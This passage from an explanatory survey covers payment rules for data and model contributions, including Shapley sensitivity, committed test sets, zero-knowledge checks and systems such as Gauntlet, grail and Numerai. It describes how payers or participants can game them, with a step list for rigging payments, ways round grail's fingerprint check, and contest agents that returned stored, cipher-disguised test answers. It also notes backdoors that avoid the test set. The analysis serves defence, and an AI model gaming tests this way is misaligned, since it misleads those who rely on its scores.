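| Tests and reports honestly | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Reports at random without testing | −0.056 | 0.080 |
| Tests and reports the opposite | −0.162 | 0.109 |
| Finds out the payer's result and reports that | 0.265 | 0.024 |

Knowing the payer's result would bring A more than five times the honest payment without running a test, and would halve B's payment.

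### How much honesty earns in the experiments

The paper tests the rule on synthetic data, heart disease records, power plant measurements and images of blood cells. One contributor tries five alternatives to submitting its true data, while the others submit theirs. The table gives the manipulation gains in the two experiments for which the paper reports exact values.

| What the contributor submits | Synthetic data, 20 contributors | Blood cells, 6 contributors |
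|---|---|---|
| Half of its data | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Data with noisy or wrong labels | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Three copies of its data | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Its data plus invented, mislabelled records | −0.36 | 0.98 |
| Data with noise added to the inputs | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Most manipulations reduced the contributor's payment, but only slightly on the blood cell data. A contributor there could withhold half its data and keep 96% of the payment, so the payment rule gives little reason to collect the second half. Copying data did not reduce the payment on the synthetic data, and it earned 0.6% more than honest reporting on the blood cell data. According to the caption of the blood cell table, honesty earned the most, but an appendix notes the exception and explains that copies made an overly uncertain model more confident.

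Honesty can also fail to be the best choice when the conditions don't hold. If the test labels were much noisier than the model assumed, a contributor could score higher by withholding data or adding noise, because this made the model's predictions more cautious. If another contributor's data contained many errors, submitting copies could also raise their score, because the copies outweighed the errors.

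The payer also has to give up budget balance, because the proof requires a price per unit of value that doesn't depend on what contributors submit. Rescaling the payments afterwards to match the revenue breaks that requirement. A cap on payments preserves only a weak form of honesty. In one experiment with a cap of 0.06, an honest contributor and one who submitted three copies would both have received the maximum.

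The paper also states that any submission that changes the model's parameters earns strictly less than an honest one. The proof holds only if the change affects the model's predictions on the test set, so a contributor loses no payment by inserting a backdoor whose trigger never appears there.

### Different payments for the same model

All of this assumes a trusted payer who neither tampers with the test set nor colludes with a contributor. But a payer can also favour some contributors less obviously, through the choice of utility function. Diehl and Wilson show that utility functions can agree completely on the final model and still lead to very different payments.

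The learning task determines only how to train a model on the full dataset. Computing semivalues such as Shapley also requires scores for models trained on small subsets, which nobody would use in practice. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression with 100 input variables. With fewer than 100 records, the ordinary method has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a method that works with less data or treat such small sets as worthless. Either choice is reasonable, and neither affects the final model. The data valuation package OpenDataVal ignores sets of fewer than five records by default, whatever the data.

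Scoring the models involves further choices. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they give different weights to the same improvement. For example, suppose the root mean squared error is 10 with no data, 2 with A's data alone, 5 with B's alone and 1 with both, and the payer splits a payment of 16 between A and B in proportion to their Shapley values.

| How the payer scores the models | A | B |
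|---|---|---|
| Fall in root mean squared error | 10.67 | 5.33 |
| Fall in mean squared error | 9.70 | 6.30 |
| Either, but treating one contributor's data as too little to use | 8.00 | 8.00 |

For models that sort cases into two classes, the payer also has to decide how bad a false alarm is. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit,

$$\mathrm{NB}=\mathrm{TPR}-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

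where TPR is the share of real cases that the model detects and FPR is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the weight on false alarms from 1 to 1.5. A hospital may have no firm basis for choosing between the two.

Diehl and Wilson measured the effect of these choices on five datasets, treating every record as a separate contributor. They varied the size below which a set of records counts as worthless, up to a tenth of the data. In a credit dataset, this choice alone changed the median record's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment between the least and most favourable versions. For some records, the difference was as much as 15 times the average.

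Shapley payments are so sensitive because sets smaller than a tenth of the data carry about a tenth of the total weight, and one more record usually makes the most difference to a small set. Paying for larger datasets doesn't necessarily average out the differences. Diehl and Wilson also valued random groups containing a tenth of the records and found that a payer could still favour a group as a whole.

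Banzhaf gives small sets almost no weight, so the treatment of small sets barely affected its rankings. But the other two choices changed Banzhaf rankings about as much as they changed Shapley rankings. With many contributors, leave-one-out doesn't depend on small sets at all. Switching between mean squared error and its square root also doesn't change the leave-one-out ranking, but it does change the payments. In the example, A's share of the leave-one-out total is 80% with the square root and 89% with mean squared error.

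*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports the same sensitivity and offers a way to check for it. The method represents each record as a point in a space with few dimensions and each utility function as a direction, then ranks the records by their order along that direction. A payer can then see how much the utility function could change before records swap places.

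### How a payer can favour chosen contributors

A payer acting in bad faith can search for the most favourable version with little extra effort.

1. Train models on a sample of sets, as for any Shapley estimate, and record the average score for each set size with and without each contributor.
2. Choose a size below which sets count as worthless, and replace the averages for smaller sets with the score for no data.
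3. Recompute all the payments from the stored averages, which requires no further training.
4. Repeat for every plausible size and keep the one that pays the favoured contributors the most.

The payer can exploit the weight on false alarms even more easily. The favoured contributors' total value is linear in that weight, so the payer only has to check the two ends of its plausible range.

This kind of manipulation is hard to detect because each version of the rule is defensible on its own. Publishing the chosen rule doesn't show whether the payer tried a hundred others first, and Diehl and Wilson conclude that transparency alone may not be enough. But an honest payer can run the same search and publish the range of payments each contributor could have received.

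The truthful rule with a hidden test leaves the payer somewhat less freedom. A Bayesian model can make predictions from any amount of data, so small sets need no special treatment. The payer also can't freely transform the logarithmic score, because doing so could weaken the incentive to be honest. But the payer still chooses the prior, which matters most when there is little data. The payer could also choose another score that rewards honest forecasts, such as the Brier score based on squared errors, which would change the payments.

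### Committing to a test before the data arrive

If the test set stays secret, contributors can't fit their data to it, but they also can't tell whether the payer chose it after seeing who submitted what. Publishing it in advance removes that doubt but lets contributors fit their data to it. The payer can resolve much of this conflict by committing to a test set before contributors submit their data and revealing it only afterward.

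*Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) describes such a design. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A hash doesn't reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches the hash.

1. The payer deposits a bounty, announces how to measure a model's error, and publishes the hashes of 100 equal parts of the test set.
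2. A program on the blockchain picks ten parts at random, and the payer has to reveal them.
3. Contributors pay a deposit and add their data, and the program updates the model after each contribution.
4. The payer reveals the other 90 parts. The program checks them against the hashes and pays each contributor according to how much their data lowered the error.

The early sample, a tenth of the test set, protects contributors from a payer who deliberately mislabels the test set and then joins anonymously with data that match the wrong labels. Such a payer could win back most of the bounty and also take honest contributors' deposits. Contributors who see the sample would probably notice the wrong labels and decline to take part.

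The sample is better at detecting widespread mislabelling than a few bad parts. If the payer confined the wrong labels to five of the 100 parts, there would be a 58% chance that all ten revealed parts were clean. With 20 bad parts, the chance falls to about 10%. A larger sample would catch more, but it would also reveal more of the test to contributors. Even a tenth of the test set could reveal the mix of background colours that made it profitable to discard good images.

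Harris and Waggoner's design also destroys any part of the bounty that contributors don't earn. If the bounty is 100 and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, contributors receive 30 and the other 70 is destroyed. This is expensive, but a payer who could recover the 70 would have a reason to choose a test on which the model does badly. In *Proof-of-Contribution-Based Design for Collaborative Machine Learning on Blockchain* (2023), the project owner similarly releases the test set after training, but can get part of the deposit back if the model doesn't improve enough. This creates the incentive that Harris and Waggoner wanted to remove.

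A payer who commits only to the test set could still run the search that Diehl and Wilson describe. That search needs the contributors' data, so it would be much harder if the payer also had to commit to the score, the weight on false alarms and how it treats small sets before receiving any data. A payer who already knows what a favoured contributor holds could still choose a rule that suits that contributor in advance.

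A payer who reveals the test at the end also needs a new one for the next round. Keeping the old test secret would only delay that need, because contributors could gradually learn what it rewards by comparing their payments for different submissions.

### Checking payments without seeing the data

Some test sets, such as those containing patient records, must stay private even after payment. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace operator who distributes $1 million among hospitals and quietly moves 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital sees only its own payment, and the regulator is not allowed to see the records needed to recalculate that payment.

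Their solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the inputs, that someone did a calculation correctly. The hospitals and the buyer first publish commitments to their data. The operator then computes the values and proves that they follow from the committed data under the agreed formula. Anyone can check the proof in under 4.6 seconds.

Proving the usual calculations would take too long, so the operator uses a simpler score. The operator sorts similar records into the same groups and values each training record by how often it shares a group with test records. On 12 datasets, the quality of these scores came within 0.033 of an established Shapley method, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the proof certifies only this score, not the effect of the data on the model that the buyer eventually trains.

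The proof would expose the operator who moved the 5%, but not a payer who chose a convenient formula or test set beforehand. The operator also sees the data and the test set, and could pass the test set to a favoured hospital that hasn't yet committed its own data. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022), which lets a buyer value data before seeing all of it, assumes that such collusion doesn't happen. Its guarantees require either the buyer or all of the data owners to be honest.

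An outside auditor with legal access to the data could check what the proof doesn't cover by inspecting the test labels and recalculating the payments under other reasonable utility functions. The recalculation would show whether the payer's choice is unusually generous to an affiliated contributor. The auditor would need an agreed standard for which functions are reasonable. Diehl and Wilson suggest that contributors could choose the utility function jointly, or that regulators could limit the choices for each field.

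## Systems that already pay by measured contribution

Several systems already pay strangers for improving a model, but those that publish their rules mostly pay for something other than finished datasets.

| System | What participants supply | What sets the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Updates to a shared language model | How much the update lowers the model's loss |
| grail | Text generated for training | Number of valid samples |
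| Numerai | Predictions of stock returns | Accuracy, and what the prediction adds to everyone else's |
| STIM licence | Songs | Number of works, and estimated influence on generated songs |

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Anyone could join without approval or identification. In each round, participants trained the current model on text from a public collection and uploaded the resulting update. A validator, who does the payer's job of measuring value, then scored the update $\Delta_p$ as

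$$\mathrm{LossScore}_p=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $L$ is its loss and $D$ is a random batch of training text. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than in real training because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many.

The score is the update's marginal contribution to the current model. It doesn't depend on the other updates from the same round, so two identical updates would each receive the full score.

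The scores varied widely from round to round even when a participant did nothing differently, and the validators could test only five participants per round. Rankings within a round were more reliable. The validator therefore ranks the tested participants and uses the results to update a long-term rating for each, as in competitive games. This rating, multiplied by a factor $\mu_p$ for doing the assigned work, gives the participant's score $s_p$. The share of the reward is

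$$x_p=\frac{(s_p-s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k-s_{\min})^2}.$$

Only the 15 highest scorers' updates enter the model, but others can earn too. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated profile of the project, reports earnings of up to 28 TAO a day.

Lidin and colleagues squared the scores so that someone with ten graphics processors would run one strong account instead of ten weak ones. This works only if scores fall quickly enough when participants divide their computing power. If the lowest score stays the same, splitting into $k$ equal accounts earns more whenever each keeps more than $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the original account's lead over that score, which is 71% for two accounts and 32% for ten. In a simulation, an account that processed twice the usual amount of text earned a clearly higher rating than a standard one, but the researchers didn't compare its pay with that of two standard accounts.

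### Catching copied and idle work

Participants can read one another's updates, so they could copy one before the round closes. They could also register several times and upload the same update from each account. Gauntlet's defence is to assign every account its own portion of text in each round. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on the assigned text than on random text, and adjusts the factor accordingly:

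$$\mu_p\leftarrow\gamma\mu_p+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{LossScore}_p^{\text{assigned}}-\mathrm{LossScore}_p^{\text{random}}\big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ determines how slowly the factor changes. Participants who train on their assigned text tend to do better on it, which keeps $\mu_p$ above zero. Someone who copies another participant's update does no better on their own assigned text than on any other, so the signs cancel out over time and the score falls towards zero.

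A participant with several accounts might still get around this check by training once on the text assigned to all of them, then uploading a slightly different version of the result from each account. Every version would have been trained on its account's assigned text, and squaring the scores wouldn't help because each account would submit a full-strength update. But the improvement on any one account's text would be smaller and might be hard to distinguish from noise. Lidin and colleagues simulated neither this strategy nor ordinary copying.

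Because validators test so few updates, a participant could also earn a good rating and then switch off the machine. The validator therefore runs less compute-intensive checks on more accounts, such as whether an update arrived on time and whether the participant's copy of the model is up to date. Each failure reduces $\mu_p$ by a quarter, so eight failures in a row leave about a tenth of its original value.

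A later run used the same system to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round, so the cap alone excluded at least 4.4 on average. The remaining rejections, at most 3.1 per round on average, are an upper limit on how much cheating the system caught, because they include updates rejected for poor quality and technical faults as well as suspected copying.

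The validators are in the best position to detect copying because they have the scores. Participants who saved the public updates could also look for near-duplicates, but proving that two accounts had the same owner would be much harder.

### Attacks on Bittensor's training projects

The clearest recorded attack on Gauntlet's operators was sabotage. Learn Bittensor reports that on Christmas Day of an unspecified year, someone disrupted the whole project by sending updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem.

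Ratings are a weak defence against this, because a single huge update can spoil the average before the sender's rating falls. The remedy in the 2025 paper is to scale all updates to the same size before averaging them, so that each of the 15 accepted updates has equal weight. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty and hostile updates. A data buyer could similarly limit each contributor's weight in training, but someone with several accounts would get several times the limit. Equal weight also wouldn't stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.

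After the larger run, the operators started a contest, called Crusades, to improve parts of the training process. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that participants "broke" the first version within a day, but doesn't explain how, and that the team immediately launched another. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the operators pay the winner about 5% of the available reward and destroy the rest, or destroy all of it if they detect cheating.

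Paying only the winner gives people little reason to enter the same work from several accounts, but it also discourages them from sharing their work. Another Bittensor project dropped winner-takes-all rewards because they had encouraged participants to hoard their models, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025). The project replaced the contest with a system in which everyone trains parts of the same model.

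In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, Schilbe describes a contest for shopping agents in which, within weeks, the leading agents were recognising the test questions and returning stored answers instead of shopping. They scored over 90%. When the operators looked for stored answers in the code, participants began to disguise them with simple ciphers. The contest pays for software, but a data contributor who knew the test questions could submit the answers as training data. Gauntlet is less exposed to this because it draws a new random batch from a very large collection for each test.

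The people who score contributions can cheat too. Bittensor's documentation describes "weight copying", in which validators copy other validators' published scores and collect fees without testing anything. One remedy is for validators to commit to their scores and reveal them later, much as a payer can commit to a test set.

Gauntlet's operators, by then called Covenant AI, announced in April 2026 that they were leaving Bittensor. They accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to their projects. Steeves denied this and said he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that Steeves then rebuilt the project with a new mechanism.

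Gauntlet pays for computation on text that the operators choose. Its check for copying works because the validator can compare each participant's work with the text they were supposed to train on, but a payer who buys unfamiliar data has no such reference.

### Paying for generated training data

The same team's grail project comes closer to buying data. It trains a language model to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its successful attempts. Participants generate the attempts with the current version of the model, and a central trainer uses them to improve it. Templar Research's *grail-v0* explains that pay depends on the number of valid attempts. The project therefore pays by volume, subject to a quality check, and pays nothing extra for attempts that improve the model more.

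Participants can save money by generating text with a smaller model. To prevent this, grail requires a short numerical fingerprint of the correct model's internal state. Validators check it at 16 positions in the text, and guessing all 16 is practically impossible. Early participants nevertheless found two ways to cheat:

- They wrote the attempt with a smaller model, then ran the finished text through the correct model to obtain the fingerprints.
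- They changed the first few words of an attempt to include the answer or a shortcut. The correct model then continued from there, and the attempts became much shorter because it no longer had to work out the answer.

Both methods worked because the fingerprint proves only that the correct model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. The operators added a second check, which calculates how likely the correct model would have been to choose each word. Text from another source contains more words that the model was unlikely to choose. Honest text occasionally fails this check, so validators ban a participant only when a large share of the sampled attempts fail. The ban lasts about two hours. Templar Research acknowledges that it hasn't ruled out some subtler methods, such as having a small model draft text for the large one to approve.

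The operators also changed the payment formula to deter people from using several accounts. A participant's weight in the payments is proportional to the fourth power of their share of all valid attempts, so splitting the same output evenly between two accounts cuts the combined weight to an eighth. Unlike Gauntlet's squared ratings, this formula makes splitting unprofitable whenever there are other participants, because dividing attempts among accounts doesn't increase their total number.

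The drawback is extreme inequality. A single processor running the standard software produces about 128 attempts in each six-minute period, while the most productive participant produces more than 7,000. That participant has 55 times the output but about nine million times the weight. In a data market, the same formula would give nearly all the money to the largest contributor and encourage honest small contributors to pool their data under one name.

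Poisoning is another concern. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) explores how participants could poison a model through shared attempts of this kind, but it is a research demonstration and does not document an attack on a paid system. In grail, the trainer uses attempts before validators finish checking them, so the validators could discover poison only after it had affected at least one round.

The remedies are hard to transfer to most data markets, because validators can recompute what the correct model would have done with a problem but not, for example, a patient's blood pressure. The way participants cheated applies more widely, because contributors to a data market would also look for properties that the payer needs but doesn't check.

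### Paying for predictions

The hedge fund Numerai pays people to predict stock returns. Participants stake some of its cryptocurrency, NMR, which puts it at risk. The fund combines their predictions into its Meta Model, giving more weight to those with larger stakes. Numerai's *Scoring* lists two main scores for payment. One is the correlation between the prediction and the target, which is based on later stock returns. The other, Meta Model Contribution (MMC), measures what the prediction adds to the Meta Model.

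Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation. The fund puts the prediction $p$ and the combined prediction $m$ on the same scale, removes the part of $p$ that $m$ already explains, and measures how well the rest matches the target $t$. With $n$ stocks and a correlation of $\rho$ between $p$ and $m$, this amounts to

$$\mathrm{MMC}=\frac{1}{n}\,t\cdot(p-\rho m).$$

Suppose $p$ and $m$ each have a correlation of 0.03 with the target. The MMC is 0.003 if they closely resemble each other, with $\rho=0.9$, and 0.024 if $\rho=0.2$. A copy of the combined prediction would earn nothing under this score.

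MMC measures whether giving a prediction slightly more weight would help, which differs from its leave-one-out value, the amount the fund would lose without it. In Signals, a Numerai tournament for participants with their own data, the combined prediction includes the one being scored, weighted by its stake. If the combined prediction is the stake-weighted average, the MMC scores, weighted by stake, sum to zero, as first-order influence scores do. For example, suppose two participants have equal stakes and uncorrelated predictions, each with a correlation of 0.03 with the target. Their combined prediction has a correlation of 0.042, so the fund would lose by dropping either one, yet both have an MMC of zero.

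Participants with good scores receive more NMR, and those with negative scores lose part of their stake. Numerai destroys the lost coins, so it doesn't profit directly from low scores. The rates have changed over time. In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, a participant understood the formula as half the correlation plus three times the MMC, before limits and a general adjustment factor. By that formula, the participant in the example who resembles the combined prediction would earn 2.4% of their stake, and the more original one 8.7%. Numerai planned to replace both scores from November 2026 with versions that first remove certain common patterns from the predictions.

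Payment is proportional to the stake, so splitting a stake among several accounts that submit the same prediction earns nothing extra. Staking more money on the copies moves the combined prediction towards theirs and lowers their MMC. A limit on the stake per account would weaken this protection. SignalNet's *Scoring v2*, from a smaller tournament of the same type, gives a hypothetical example in which someone gets around such a limit by opening ten accounts and earns 400 coins instead of 40.

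Second-hand notes on Numerai by kbalavignesh (2024) describe correlation with other participants as easy to game. According to the notes, Numerai encourages variety by giving participants different targets instead of relying on penalties for similarity. Numerai receives every prediction, so it could look for groups of accounts that act together. Other participants would have little chance of noticing such groups because they don't see the predictions.

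Numerai's strongest protection against manipulation is that it scores predictions against stock returns that don't yet exist when participants submit them. Participants can't fit their work to those returns, and the fund can't choose returns that suit a favoured participant. A data market could similarly value hospital records by how well they help predict next year's admissions. However, contributors would have to wait for their money, and the payer would still have to train models on different sets of data to measure each contribution, whereas Numerai can score each prediction directly.

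Stakes would also work in a data market, letting a payer punish harmful submissions. But stakes exclude people who have good data and no money to risk, and honest participants can lose part of their stake through bad luck.

### Paying for songs that influence generated music

The Swedish music rights society STIM pays for training data under a licence it announced in September 2025, which allows AI companies to train on its members' songs. Desmarais (2025) reports that the first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs, and that the company Sureel supplies the technology for tracing those songs back to the originals.

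STIM shares payments for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides payments for generated music among the works that the attribution technology identifies as influences. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM divides these payments according to how the AI service used the works in training. It describes attribution as relatively new and untested. At the launch, STIM did not specify what share of revenue rights holders would receive.

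The equal division pays by volume, so a member could gain by registering many short or nearly identical works. Attribution reduces the reward for padding, but it has the weaknesses of influence scores. A musician might alter a recording so that the attribution technology detects its influence in more songs, much as contributors multiplied their pay in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Members might also manipulate the songs that determine the payments, because users, rather than the payer, choose what to generate. If the licence pooled subscription revenue and divided it according to influence, a member could subscribe and generate thousands of songs in their own style. Suppose a subscription costs 10 a month and the pool for rights holders is 100,000. A member who generated 1% of all songs, and received full credit for them, would collect 1,000. If users instead paid a fee for each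 song, and rights holders received only part of it, the member would lose money.

These manipulations are possible but have not been reported. STIM, Sureel and the AI service would be best placed to detect them, because together they know which works are in the licence, what users generate and how the technology assigns credit. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* says the system makes revenues auditable in real time. An audit can show that payments follow the attribution scores, but not that the songs had the claimed influence.
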